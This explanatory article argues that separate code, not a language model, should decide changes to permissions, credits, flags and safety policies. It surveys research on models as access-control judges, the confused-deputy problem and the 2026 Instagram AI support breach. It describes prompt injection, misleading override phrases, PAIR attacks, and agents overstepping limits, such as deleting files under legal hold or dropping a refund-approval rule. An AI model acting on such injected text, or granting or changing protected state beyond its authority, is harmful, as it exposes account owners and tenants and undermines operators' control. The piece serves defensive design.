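# Keeping permissions, credits, feature flags and safety policies out of an AI model's control

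## What does it mean for a model's output to grant a permission?

A language model is a program that takes in text and continues it piece by piece, using patterns learned from a very large body of writing. The text it produces changes nothing by itself. If a model writes that Alice is now an administrator, Alice gains no new powers unless other software treats that sentence, or something derived from it, as a reason to change a record.

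AI services now contain a good deal of software that looks up accounts, pays refunds, edits files and changes settings. Some of the records this software can reach determine what anyone may do or spend. These records are the service's protected state: its permissions, entitlements, credit balances, feature flags, registry assets and safety policies. A model's output grants a permission whenever it is the only basis for changing one of these records or for letting an action go ahead.

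### How text becomes an action

An agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and other software carries them out. The model requests each action through a tool call, which names an operation and fills in its arguments in a structured format. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, describes a contract between application and model. The developer lists the available operations and the form of their inputs, the model picks one and writes the request, and the developer's code runs the operation and returns the result. "The model never runs anything on its own," Anthropic writes. For a few tools, such as web search, ordinary software on Anthropic's servers runs the operation instead of the developer's code.

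OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same exchange in five steps. The application sends the model a prompt and a list of tools, receives a tool call, executes code with the model's arguments, sends the output back, and receives a final answer or further tool calls. OpenAI's sample tools include fetching the weather, reading a user's account details and issuing refunds for lost orders. The model calls each of these in much the same way, by giving a name and filling in some fields. Only the code behind the name determines whether a call fetches a forecast or issues a refund.

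*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, cites a count of 177,436 of these tools created between November 2024 and February 2026. The count covers public repositories for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to outside systems. A growing share of the tools take actions.

### Two companies on one service

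An invented service, used here as an example, hosts AI assistants for two companies, A and B. Each company is a tenant, one of the customer organisations that share the service. Each has its own users, a balance of prepaid credits that its assistants use, feature flags, a list of registered models and a safety policy. Alice, who works at company A, is allowed to view its bills but not to change anyone's role.

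The service also runs one support agent, which answers account questions from users of both companies. The agent needs access to A's and B's records, so it can reach far more than any single person who talks to it.

Suppose Alice asks to become an administrator, and the model responds with a tool call to make her one. This tool call is a proposal. Code then performs authorisation by looking up who is logged in, finding that Alice has no right to change roles, and refusing the call. Execution would have been the write to the table of roles, but it never happens. The model receives the refusal as the result of its tool call and can tell Alice to ask one of A's administrators.

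*Faramesh* (2026), a design for controlling what agents execute, distinguishes proposal, authorisation and execution. A proposal is reversible and untrusted, so the model can explore any number of bad ideas without consequence. Authorisation has no side effects and is deterministic, so the same request against the same records always gets the same answer. Execution changes something outside the system and can't simply be undone.

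Suresh and Gao (2026) observe in *AgentCap* that agents commonly treat choosing an action as also deciding that someone is allowed to take it. The agent holds credentials, the keys or tokens that other systems accept, and these often stay valid for a whole session, so any call the model picks succeeds. If an outsider steers the model through prompt injection (text in its input that causes it to follow the outsider's instructions), no separate permission check stops the resulting calls.

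The merger is easy to overlook because the system usually does check the user's identity. The *Glossary* for digital identity from NIST, the US standards agency, defines authentication as the process by which someone proves control of the password, key or similar item attached to an account. Authorisation is the decision to grant access, typically made by automatically evaluating the person's attributes. Alice's login authenticates her but does not determine anything about roles.

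The gap widens when an agent sits between Alice and the system that holds the roles. Even if the support agent authenticates correctly, its credentials identify only the calling program, not Alice. Red Hat separates five identities in a single AI request: the end user, the application, each internal component, the tool, and the model that produced the output. Its security team warns that failures often occur when these are collapsed into one shared agent credential. For Alice's request, the identity that matters is hers, and a shared credential hides it.

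### What a single wrong write can do

Each kind of protected state specifies something different about a principal. A principal is a person, organisation or program on whose behalf an action takes place and whose rights the system can look up.

| Record | What it settles | One wrong write |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | Which actions a principal may take, often bundled into roles | Alice becomes an administrator of company A and can promote others |
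| Entitlement | Which features, quotas or service levels a tenant or user holds, usually by contract or payment | Company B loses a service level it pays for, or gains one it never bought |
| Credit balance | How much a tenant can still spend | An extra zero lets company A run up costs that the service has to bear |
| Feature flag | Whether a piece of software behaviour is on, without a new release | An unfinished export function goes live for every user at company B |
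| Registry asset | Which version of a model, prompt, tool or package running systems load from a catalogue | Company A's assistants start up with an untested prompt |
| Safety policy | What an AI system may do or say: filters, lists of allowed tools, approval rules | Refunds at company B stop needing a person's approval |

Errors in these records are worse than errors in ordinary data because other software consults the records when making later decisions. A false statement in a chat reply misleads whoever reads it, but a false entry in the table of roles causes correctly working code to approve every later request that depends on it. Suresh and Gao treat their system's policy as security-critical configuration that the deploying organisation supplies, never as something to infer from the model, and they concede that the system's checks cannot make up for a policy that permits too much.

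The less obvious entries in the table can also expand an agent's access. Surapani and colleagues describe an agent that somebody approved to read a calendar and that later gains access to email or payments because its list of tools has changed, even though nobody has deployed new code. They want such a change to require fresh approval, which in effect treats the tool list as a permission record.

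### Five routes from output to authority

A developer can hand authority to a model without ever deciding to, and only one of the common ways involves an obviously powerful tool.

A model's output can grant a permission when an application reads it as a verdict. Suppose company B's customers request refunds in a chat window. The application sends each request to a model along with the refund rules, searches the reply for the word "approved", and pays if it finds the word. The developer may think of the model as a classifier, but its reply authorises the refund because the application checks nothing else before paying.

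Anthropic advises developers who extract decisions from free text by pattern matching to use a tool call instead. This makes the software more reliable, but a field marked "approved: true" carries no more authority than the sentence it replaces if a model filled it in. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that a single structured request can contain a recipient, a file path, a message and an approval state, and that each of these needs its own source of authority. Under that design, a model could write the message freely, but the approval would have to come from a source with the right to approve.

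A model's verdict can also be harmless or helpful, depending on what would happen without it. *AuthorityLens* (2026) examined 13 configurations of three coding agents (Codex, OpenCode and Gemini CLI) against 599 authority-related outcomes. In Gemini CLI, turning on model review did not change what the system could do, but it increased the number of parties that had to act together to do it. If the same reviewer instead replaced the human approver, its approval alone would be enough, as in the refund chat.

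A model can grant a permission by calling an administrative tool. Suppose a service's staff once used the support agent to correct mistaken roles, and the role-changing tool is still on its list. Alice asks for a promotion, and the model calls the tool. The change succeeds because the tool connects to the database under the agent's own powerful account. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, an entry in a widely used list of weaknesses from a non-profit software-security organisation, covers both mistakes, with examples of tools left available after a trial was abandoned and a tool meant for one user's documents that logs in with an account that can open everyone's. OWASP (2026) has since issued a new edition, in which excessive agency moved from sixth place to third, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*.

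OpenAI advises developers not to make a model fill in arguments that the application already knows. If the user has already picked an order from a menu, the code should supply the order number, and the refund tool should have no argument for it. OpenAI offers this advice as a way to reduce the model's work, but it also helps with permissions. If the code supplies the company name in the same way, the model has no field in which it could direct Alice's request to company B.

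Another program may run the model's text as a command. Company A's report builder uses a model to turn questions into database queries, then runs them unchecked. When a user asks about last month's usage, the model writes a query that also updates the table of credit balances. The developer gave the model no administrative tool, but the database connection let the query change the balances. OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* compares this practice to giving users indirect access to additional functions, and lists privilege escalation as a possible result. In an example from an older version of the entry, OWASP's *LLM02*, a chatbot passes its reply unchecked to a plugin that also offers administrative functions meant for a different, privileged model, and the plugin shuts down for maintenance. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* lists this weakness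 last of ten in the 2026 edition, but that ranking shows only relative priority and doesn't justify running the query.

A model may write a file that some system later loads as configuration. Suppose an engineer asks a coding agent to tidy the folder where a service keeps its settings. While rewriting several files, the agent drops the line that requires a person to approve refunds at company B. The change to the safety policy takes effect overnight, when a scheduled job loads the folder. A check on the tool call would have found a request to write a text file in a folder the agent was allowed to write to. Whoever gave the agent that access also gave it control over the approval rule, probably without noticing.

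Finally, a person may act on the model's advice. An administrator at company B asks the support agent whether a contractor's request for billing access looks normal. The agent replies that contractors usually have it, and she grants the role. Every check passes because she is allowed to grant roles. If she weighed the request herself, the decision was arguably hers rather than the model's. But if she and her colleagues approve whatever the agent recommends, its recommendation determines the outcome about as surely as a tool call would. According to TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*, the separate OWASP list for agents includes the exploitation of people's trust in them.

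### The model proposes, separate code decides

The design rule is that a model may propose a change to protected state, and separate code decides whether the change happens. Much current guidance contains some version of this rule. Red Hat says that the model should never be the authority and that authorisation must not depend on how the model interprets a request. OWASP places the decision in the downstream systems that receive the agent's calls, and Android Developers' *Mitigate excessive agency vulnerabilities* says that app back ends should authenticate, authorise and validate for themselves. This advice is unusually consistent, though agreement among advisers is weaker evidence than a measurement.

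The permission check must be separate from the model, so instructions in a prompt do not qualify. *AI Is Not Your Policy Engine (And That's a Good Thing)* gives the example of telling a model to summarise only the documents that the user is allowed to see, and describes this as guidance mistaken for enforcement. Code that takes the user's identity from the model's arguments also fails, because the model could name anyone. The code has to get the user's identity from the login session and their permissions from records that the model cannot write.

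A permission system can still use what the model supplies, within limits. In Suresh and Gao's system, the model declares a purpose for every request, such as paying a bill. The system checks that purpose against a list that the policy's author approved in advance for that operation, rather than accepting it as proof of good intentions. It ties any resulting permission to that purpose, so the agent cannot reuse the permission for another.

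*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) divides the work further between a planner that drafts actions, a policy gate that approves or rejects them, an executor that has the necessary privileges but performs only approved actions, and an auditor that reviews the record on a schedule. Each approval covers only the exact bytes that will run and can be used only once.

At the two companies, the rule closes some routes more fully than others. Code can confirm that a refund matches a real order by the customer who is asking, and use the model's opinion only as a possible reason to refuse. It can look up Alice's rights before changing a role, run the report builder under a read-only account, and hold back a settings file until someone authorised to change policy approves it. For the administrator who trusts the agent's advice, code can check that she may grant the role and that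 the system grants the role she approved. But she still has to judge whether to grant it, and the model has already influenced that judgement.

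## Can a model be trusted to decide who may do what?

The separate code that decides whether a proposed change happens could in principle call a second language model. A developer could give this model company A's rules and Alice's request for a role change, and have it output "allow" or "refuse". The model would be separate from the agent that proposed the change, and it could handle requests that nobody foresaw when writing the rules. The objection to this design is based on a standard for permission checks that is much older than language models.

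### What a permission check has to guarantee

James P. Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, written for the US Air Force in 1972, described a reference monitor, a component that checks every attempt by a program to access data against a record of who may do what. Anderson required that every access go through the mechanism that does this checking, that nobody be able to tamper with it, and that it be small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

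A service shouldn't rely on a language model alone to guard protected state if the model falls short on even one of these requirements. A permission check doesn't protect against requests that can skip it. If requesters can alter the check, they can make it approve whatever they want. If nobody can fully examine the check, it may have either fault without anyone knowing.

A model can meet the requirement that every access be checked if ordinary software calls it each time and obeys its answer. The requirement is harder to meet when a single model both checks the request and carries it out, because nothing forces the rest of its output to follow the result of the check. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (Klisura, Khoury and colleagues, 2025) found that smaller models sometimes wrote "Access Denied" and then wrote the forbidden database query anyway.

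Tampering is a more basic problem. Conventional code keeps the rules separate from the request, so nothing Alice writes in her message affects the lookup of her rights.

A language model receives the rules, the user's identity and the request as one stretch of text, and any part of that text can affect its answer. Developers can mark off the rules and train the model to prioritize them, which makes it less likely to follow instructions hidden in a request but doesn't rule it out. An attacker can therefore influence the model's decision by writing something it must read to do its job, without breaking into the server or editing the rules. This attack, called prompt injection, means the model doesn't meet the requirement of tamper resistance.

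In *Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations*, Almheiri, Kongrat and colleagues (2025) tried simple versions of this attack. They trained a small Llama model to grant or deny requests according to the user's role, then began forbidden requests with misleading phrases, such as a claim to be asking as the chief executive or an order to respond regardless of policy. The model got 30% of these requests wrong, and still got 13% wrong after they added similar examples to its training.

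A developer could prevent prompt injection by showing the model only trusted fields, such as a user ID, an action name and a record ID, so that no text written by outsiders reaches it. But those fields usually leave little for a language model to interpret, and a table lookup would make the same decision.

The two kinds of check differ just as clearly on the size requirement. Klisura and colleagues define a database query as permitted if every table it uses, and every column it uses from those tables, is on the user's list. A programmer can read these conditions and write a test for each way of breaking them. One of the models in the same study has about seven billion numerical parameters. Nobody can work out from them how it will respond to every possible request, so testers can only try a sample.

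Few commercial systems fully meet Anderson's standard either. A modern database engine contains far more code than one person could verify. But its permission rules are explicit, and an engineer who finds a wrong decision can reproduce it, trace it to a line of code or a record, and fix it.

*AI Is Not Your Policy Engine* goes further, arguing that authorisation should finish before anyone builds a prompt, so that the model never receives data the user isn't allowed to see. The post reasons from the nature of language models and offers no measurements, so it can't establish how often a model would get a decision wrong.

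### How often models decide wrongly

Klisura and colleagues measured this on databases, where a program can work out the correct answer. They used Spider and BIRD, two public collections of questions for testing whether models can turn plain English into SQL, the standard language for database queries. They moved the databases to PostgreSQL, a database system, and created four roles for each. One role could read everything, another only some tables, another only some columns of each table, and the most restricted only a little non-sensitive data. This gave about 55,000 test questions across 233 databases. A conventional program then labelled each question as permitted or forbidden for the role asking it.

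The researchers compared three designs. With plain prompting, one model read the policy and either wrote the query or refused. In the generator-verifier design, one model wrote the query and another compared it with the policy. With fine-tuning, a model learned when to answer and when to refuse through further training on examples.

They scored refusals with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that is high only when a model refuses most forbidden questions and few permitted ones. On Spider, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini scored 0.80 with plain prompting and 0.88 with a verifier. A fine-tuned version of Mistral-7B did best, at 0.93, but it scored only 0.66 on BIRD, whose databases it had not seen in training.

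Longer policies caused the most trouble. As the average policy on BIRD grew from about 2,700 characters to about 22,700, the reported rate of wrong grants rose from 5.5% to 33% for the generator-verifier design and from 8% to 40% for the fine-tuned model. The exact percentages are uncertain because the same table also lists the verifier as catching 97.4% of forbidden questions for long policies, which would leave fewer than 3% wrongly granted. But the verifier's F1 score also fell, from 0.90 to 0.69, so the evidence of a decline doesn't depend on those percentages. This is a problem for a service like the one companies A and B share, because policies tend to grow as customers, roles and exceptions accumulate.

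All the models in this experiment were small or are now dated, and current ones would probably make fewer mistakes. But the labelling program already had the answers, so a better model would only get closer to matching it. Ordinary code can check the tables and columns in a query after a model writes it, and PostgreSQL can enforce the same permissions itself.

The case for letting a model decide is stronger when nobody has written the rules down. In *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?*, Groschupp, Lain and colleagues (2025) studied the permissions that smartphone apps request, such as access to the camera or contacts. They collected 14,682 decisions from 307 people, each of whom also described their privacy preferences in a few sentences. Six models then made the same decisions without seeing those preferences, and matched the majority of users on 75% to 86% of the tasks,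 depending on the model.

In six of the tasks, an app asked for something it plainly did not need. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 denied all six requests, while Grok 3 and DeepSeek-V3 denied only three. A majority of users denied four, so the two GPT models were more careful than most users. Even with no attacker trying to deceive them, the weaker models sometimes accepted a plausible excuse, such as that a booking app needs the user's location because it offers a location-based service.

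GPT-4o matched individual users' decisions less often than it matched the majority's. It agreed with individuals 66% of the time, and 70% when it was given their stated preferences. This personalisation greatly increased agreement for some users but reduced it for others.

These results don't carry over easily to protected state. The owner of a phone has the right to decide what its apps may see, so a model that predicts the owner's wishes approximates the real source of authority. Alice's wish to be an administrator gives her no right to become one. She has that right only if company A has granted it, and a prediction of what A would probably want can't replace a record of what A granted. Groschupp and colleagues also assumed that apps would not try to trick the model with prompt injection, but a shared service can't assume that of everyone who sends it text.

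### When a correct decision leads to a wrong one

A model's earlier decisions can also lead it to make a wrong one, even when each earlier decision was right. In *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents*, Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models from nine developers, all small enough to run on a single graphics processor. Each model acted as a guard for a queue of ten requests and could carry out each one, skip it or ask the user.

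In one set of tasks, the guard was clearing out old files, some of which carried a legal hold, a mark that forbids deletion while a legal matter is open. The researchers built pairs of queues that differed only in the third file. It was an ordinary file in one queue, and in the other it was a file whose hold the legal department had lifted, so deleting it was correct. The seventh file in both queues was still on hold.

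Deleting the file with the lifted hold made the guard more likely to delete the one that was still protected. Across the file task and two similar tasks with refunds and software packages, Nemotron-3.5-Lightning, a model released in August 2026, broke the restriction in 84 of 1,536 runs after handling an ordinary item, and in 813 after handling an item whose restriction had been lifted. Qwen3.5-9B went from 1 violation in 192 runs to 45. The least affected model went from no violations to four in 1,536 runs.

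To find the cause, Tian and colleagues edited the guards' histories. When they replaced the earlier deletion with a skip, the guards became more likely to skip the protected file too. The guards were repeating their earlier action on a similar item instead of checking the status of the new one. Writing each item's status beside it removed at least 87% of the effect in every model the researchers tested. They point out that a system with access to the true status could itself block the action.

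This experiment was demanding in one respect, because the instructions never stated the rule and the guards had to infer it from the markings. But the pattern also appeared when the researchers stated a rule. In the telecom part of τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, they told the model not to lift a phone line's suspension after the line's contract had ended. All four models they tried broke this rule more often just after correctly lifting a similar suspension.

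This kind of failure is hard for an auditor to trace because every decision before the violation was correct and nobody had planted instructions. Two of the models released the protected item even though they still distinguished it internally. The researchers found this by examining the models' activations, the numbers a model computes while it processes text.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

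A low error rate offers less protection than it seems to when someone can keep trying. Suppose a model wrongly grants a forbidden request with probability p, so that it correctly refuses with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one has no bearing on the next, the chance of n correct refusals in a row is (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one wrong grant is therefore

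1 − (1 − p)^n.

If a model correctly denies 99.5% of forbidden requests, p is 0.5%. If someone makes 200 attempts, the chance that all of them fail is 0.995^200, or about 37%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%.

| Error rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 200 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 63% | 99% |
| 0.05% | 0.5% | 10% | 39% |

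A program can send 200 requests in minutes, and one success may be enough to compromise protected state. If Alice becomes an administrator on the 140th attempt, the earlier correct refusals make no difference, because the roles table now lists her as an administrator.

The formula can overstate the risk when errors cluster on particular requests. Suppose the model always grants one particular request out of 200 forbidden ones and never grants the other 199. The average error rate is 0.5%. Someone who picks one request at random and sends it 200 times has a 0.5% chance of success, because the model responds the same way each time, but someone who sends each of the 200 requests once is certain to succeed.

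Real models lie somewhere between these cases. Tian and colleagues sent guards the same request ten times, each time in a new session. When the queue contained an earlier item whose restriction had been lifted, Qwen3.5-4B released the protected item at least once in 45% of cases, compared with 7% without the earlier item. The formula would predict 97%, based on the model's average error rate of about 30% in the main experiment. Nemotron-3.5-Lightning released the protected item at least once in 75% of cases with the earlier item and 18% without it.

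Attempts can also affect each other in a way that helps the attacker. An attacker who reads each refusal and rewords the next request may succeed more often as the attempts go on, so a success rate measured on first attempts would understate the danger. A service can reduce n, the number of attempts, by limiting them or locking accounts, but this doesn't change p, the chance that each attempt succeeds.

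Deterministic permission code gives the same answer to the same request every time, so a user gains nothing by repeating it. If the rule correctly denies the request, the 200th attempt fails like the first, whereas a rule that wrongly allows it will do so on the first attempt.

### The case for training authorisation into models

Some researchers want models to take part in authorisation, or to take it over. *LLMAC* (Zisad, 2026) argues that conventional systems cope badly with modern organisations. Roles multiply until nobody can manage them, rules based on many attributes are hard to write and maintain, and some decisions depend on the stage a piece of work has reached. The paper argues that a model could learn from examples, handle roles, attributes and work stages in one system, and explain each decision in plain language to users and auditors.

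Zisad tested the idea on a system for submitting, reviewing and grading homework, with seven policies, one of which allows grading only after at least two reviews. After training on 1,000 synthetic examples or fewer, Mistral 7B made the right decision 98.5% of the time. Role-based access control was right 14.5% of the time, ownership-based control 27.5%, and attribute-based control 58.5%.

The comparison is less favourable to models than it looks, because the rule-based systems evidently lacked the conditions that the policies required. They scored 0% on grading homework, although counting two reviews is a simple task for code. Zisad computed the correct answers by evaluating the policies in software, so a conventional program already got every case right. The trained model scored 1.5 percentage points lower than that program.

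*Chain-of-Authorization* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) starts from the limits of filters outside the model. Such a filter is separate from the model's reasoning and can be too rigid when users, documents and tools all have different access levels. Some knowledge is also stored in the model's parameters, where database permissions can't restrict access to it. If a company trains a model on its personnel files and opens it to all staff, the model itself may need to learn what it can tell each person.

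In Li and colleagues' design, ordinary software inserts labels for the user's permissions into the model's instructions. Before responding, the model must write out which permission the request needs, which permissions the user has, and whether they match. The researchers trained three models on examples of matching permissions, mismatched permissions and users with no permissions. The trained models refused nearly 100% of unauthorised requests across five sets of tasks. When users had permission, the models scored within about one percentage point of ordinarily trained models on phone-control tasks, but fell further behind on some of the question-answering tasks.

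The role-aware models of Almheiri and colleagues are similarly meant to give a chief executive and a researcher different answers to the same question. Their most accurate model was right 90% of the time, but it wrongly granted 18.9% of the forbidden requests and wrongly denied 4.7% of the permitted ones. Models did well at rejecting roles that didn't exist in the organisation and much worse at rejecting real employees, like Alice, who asked for something above their level.

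Accuracy in cooperative tests is weak evidence of how well a model will resist an adaptive attacker, who watches how a defence responds and adjusts. Zisad leaves prompt injection to future work. Almheiri and colleagues used a prepared set of misleading phrases. Li and colleagues tested this most thoroughly, using fixed attack prompts, persuasive rewrites and PAIR, in which one model keeps revising its attack based on the target's answers.

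The results for Chain-of-Authorization look strong. Among users who held some permissions but not the right ones, no attack succeeded more than 0.27% of the time. But the researchers ran these attacks on only one set of questions, with 732 in its test portion. Even zero successes in 732 independent attempts would be compatible with a true success rate of about 0.4%.

The PAIR results are also odd, because the attack worked less often than simply asking. For users without any permissions, the smallest model let through 6.5% of plain questions but only 0.7% of those that PAIR had revised. A rival method failed on every plain question in one test but on only 6% of the PAIR versions. PAIR was probably badly suited to the task, so these results are weak evidence that the trained models would resist an attacker who studied them.

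Li and colleagues also tested whether the model's written-out reasoning controls its final response. When they inserted a false finding that the permissions did not match, refusals rose from 0% to 100%. They present this as evidence that the model's security depends on its reasoning. But an attacker who could get the model to write that the permissions matched when they did not might gain access in the same way. The reported experiment tested only false findings that led to refusal.

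Training can greatly reduce particular weaknesses. Tian and colleagues trained eleven of their guards on the decisions of a less affected model, and nearly all runs on new examples of the same tasks were then safe. Two of those guards did not keep the full benefit on kinds of task not covered in training. The researchers did not test a requester that deliberately searched for harmful precedents.

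The best reason to put authorisation inside a model mostly doesn't apply to protected state, because roles, balances and flags are database records, and software can withhold them or refuse changes to them without using a model. Training a model to handle authorisation also creates a maintenance problem. An administrator can change a permission table at once, but Almheiri and colleagues did not address how to add or change roles after training.

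### Wrong rules and useful advice

Deterministic rules can also be wrong. The rule-based systems in Zisad's test failed on every grading request, and they would have failed in the same way each time. A rule that wrongly gives contractors access to billing at company B will let in every contractor on the first attempt. People make poor decisions too. In the study by Groschupp and colleagues, users allowed 45% of the app requests that the researchers considered unnecessary. The advantage of code is that developers can read and test a wrong rule, then correct it for everyone at once.

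Models can help write such rules. Zisad reviews several projects in which models turned compliance documents or plain descriptions of who may do what into structured policies. The quality of the policies depended heavily on the prompts, and one approach risked producing conflicting rules. But a faulty draft does no harm until someone puts it into force. Before then, a person can read it and software can test it on known cases, such as checking that Alice still can't change roles.

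A model can also advise on individual requests, but it matters whether its advice can only block a request or can also grant one. If a request goes ahead only when the permission check allows it and the model doesn't block it, an attacker who completely controls the model still can't obtain anything the check refuses, and can at worst block requests that should have succeeded. If approval from either the check or the model is enough, the attacker needs to control only the model, and every wrong grant by the model becomes a wrong grant by the service.

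A model's advice to refuse can therefore add protection when the rules are too loose. A model might notice that a contractor with valid billing access is exporting years of invoices at night, and hold the request until someone reviews it. Users may also accept a model's refusal more readily than its permission. When Groschupp and colleagues showed people model decisions that differed from their own, those who had first allowed access accepted the model's refusal 60% of the time, while those who had first denied access accepted its permission only 27% of the time.

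Wrongful refusals still cause problems. The most accurate role-aware model would refuse about 4.7% of permitted requests, and the versions that wrote full answers instead of a simple yes or no refused between 17% and 23% on the same data. People who can't do their work may ask for broader roles or borrow a colleague's account, and either would undo some of the protection. An outsider who can influence the model might also deliberately block a customer's requests.

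A model's refusal can preserve access that someone is trying to remove. If an administrator asks to remove a contractor's billing role and the model refuses, the contractor keeps the role. For requests like this, it is safer to let the removal go through once the permission check approves it, and to send any objection from the model to a person afterwards.

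## How does a system lend its authority to a stranger?

A permission check can be ordinary, predictable code and still approve anyone's request if it looks up the wrong party's rights. When Alice asks a support agent for a promotion and the database checks only the agent's rights, it approves the change. The agent is then a confused deputy, because it has used its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it.

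### The compiler that overwrote the bills

The term "confused deputy" comes from Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which briefly describes an accident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Hardy calls the story nearly true because he changed some inessential details.

Tymshare's customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions, and could name a file to receive its debugging output. Tymshare wanted to know which language features people used, so its staff had the compiler record statistics in a file in a system directory. To allow this, they gave the compiler a licence to write to any file in that directory.

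The same directory held the billing records. A customer learned the name of the billing file and named it as the destination for the compiler's debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which confirmed that the compiler had a licence to write there. The debugging output then overwrote Tymshare's billing records.

The operating system checked whether the compiler had permission to write to the file, but nothing checked whether the customer did.

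Hardy looked for faulty code and found none. The compiler could have refused to write to any file in the system directory, but the directory's name didn't exist yet when programmers wrote the code for debugging output, and some users might have had good reason to send output there. It could have refused the billing file by name, but the directory held other sensitive files and could gain more. The code had been correct until the staff granted the licence. To foresee the danger, the staff would have had to examine every case where the compiler wrote a file.

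Staff can repeat this mistake in an AI service by giving an existing agent a new right. If they let the support agent edit a table of roles that it could previously only read, Alice's once harmless request can succeed, even though nobody has changed the agent's code or instructions.

The compiler's licence is an example of ambient authority, meaning rights that a program can use without specifying for whom it is acting. The compiler needed Tymshare's authority to write the statistics and the customer's to write the debugging output. But it made both requests to the operating system by giving a file name, and could not specify which authority applied. A support agent that makes every change through one shared credential has the same problem.

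Tymshare's first fix was a new operation that let a program choose between its own rights and its user's. If the compiler chose the customer's rights when writing debugging output, an attempt to write to the billing file would fail. But some programs needed more than two sets of rights, and rights over things other than files had to be handled separately. The rules for opening a file also kept growing, and the last time Hardy wrote them down, they contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

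Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a resource and carry the right to use it. Under this design, Tymshare would have given the compiler a capability for the statistics file alone, and each customer would have supplied a capability for the debugging output file. A customer with no right to the billing file could not have supplied a capability for it, so knowing the file's name would have been useless.

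He had a commercial interest in this conclusion, because he was senior architect at Key Logic, which had built an operating system on capabilities. Permission tables can also prevent this accident if every request identifies the person behind it and the check uses that person's rights. This is hard to do for every request, including those that pass through several programs.

*Security Like It's 1977* (2026), a post from the security company Semgrep, predicts that AI agents will make confused deputies more common and also recommends capabilities. Agents give a stranger more opportunities than the compiler did. Tymshare's customer controlled one file name, while a person chatting with an agent can influence which tool it calls and what it writes in every field the model fills in.

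### Instagram's account recovery

In spring 2026, outsiders took over thousands of Instagram accounts through an AI-assisted support tool that Meta had built for people locked out of their accounts. Meta had announced in March that it was extending AI support to all Facebook and Instagram accounts and that the system would be able to reset passwords, according to 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*, which broke the story. The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) date the breach to 17 April and its discovery to 31 May.

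The press mostly described a chatbot that attackers had fooled. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) quoted Ian Goldin, a threat researcher, who compared such bots to human support staff who can be talked into granting access. But fooling the chatbot apparently took little effort, since 404 Media reported that the attackers simply asked. According to Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* (2026), the tool also seems to have relied on a user's location, which an outsider can fake.

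Meta disputes that the chatbot was at fault. In *Incident Notification* (2026), its 5 June letter to Nebraska's attorney general, Meta states that the tool "worked properly and functioned as intended" and blames a bug in "a separate code path". Whittaker (2026) found the same explanation in Meta's letter to Maine, but still wrote in *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* that hackers had repeatedly tricked the chatbot.

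| | Press accounts | Meta's letter |
|---|---|---|
| What the outsider asked for | A new email address on someone else's account | A password reset link, sent to an address the outsider supplied |
| What the system sent to that address | A one-time code that allowed a password reset | The reset link |
| What went wrong | The chatbot did what a stranger asked | Separate code failed to compare the address with the one on the account |
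| Whether a second login step helped | Attackers said it stopped them, but researchers cited by Engadget said it did not | It kept outsiders from logging in, even after a password reset |

Reporters worked largely from screenshots and recordings of chats, which show the chatbot's replies but not the software behind them. eWeek's *Meta AI Support Exploit Hijacks Obama White House Instagram Account* adds that the news site TechCrunch confirmed the outsider's inbox in one video had received a code. Meta can see the software, but it has an interest in defending its product. Both accounts could be largely true, because a chatbot might pass on any address it receives if its designers expect later code to check the address.

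Under either explanation, the stranger supplied the email address, and Meta's recovery system supplied the authority to reset the password. The system could send reset messages for any Instagram account, and it did so for people who had no right to the accounts they named. Tymshare's accident had the same structure, with the customer supplying a file name and the company supplying the licence.

The missing check matters whichever explanation is right. If attackers fooled the model, code that compared their address with the one on file would still have refused the reset. If the model did its job and the separate code failed, the failure was in that comparison. A more suspicious chatbot might have turned some attackers away, but they had 44 days to try again.

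Two-factor authentication, the second login step, worked as an independent check because it required a code or device that the attackers didn't have and couldn't get through the chat. According to KrebsOnSecurity, the attackers told their followers that the method failed on accounts with this protection, and Meta also said in its letter that they could not log in to those accounts. The researchers cited by Engadget claimed that the method did work on them, but that was before Meta had published its explanation. The agreement between Meta and the attackers is better evidence, since the attackers had every reason to claim wider success.

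Maine's listing puts the number of people affected by the breach at 20,225. Whittaker treats this as a minimum, but The Decoder's *Instagram AI chatbot breach may have affected over to 20,000 accounts* (2026) reports that Meta calls it an upper bound because some of the resets may have come from the accounts' real owners. Meta gives the same reason in its Nebraska letter for calling its count of 37 users there an upper bound.

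Isaac and Tan's *In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram accounts were attacked* (2026), a New York Times article based on internal Meta documents, reports that attackers breached 20,000 of about 34,000 affected accounts and changed the user names on more than 3,500. The other 14,000 may include accounts where the attackers reset the password but were stopped by a second login step, though this explanation isn't in the article.

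The starting date is also uncertain. Engadget cites 404 Media's finding that people on Telegram had been discussing the weakness since March, several weeks before the date in Maine's listing.

#### Checking someone who can't log in

Stack Overflow's *AI agents expose the security checks you never actually wrote* (2026) proposes a fix of only a few lines. The code confirms that the logged-in user owns the account before adding a recovery address.

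Requiring a valid session works for a logged-in user who wants to change an address. But people use account recovery because they can't log in, so the same check would refuse all of them. The system needs other evidence of ownership, which the service should have recorded before the request arrived. The email address already on the account is the obvious choice. In its letter, Meta promises that by the time the tool returns, the system will compare the address in each request with existing account information before starting a reset.

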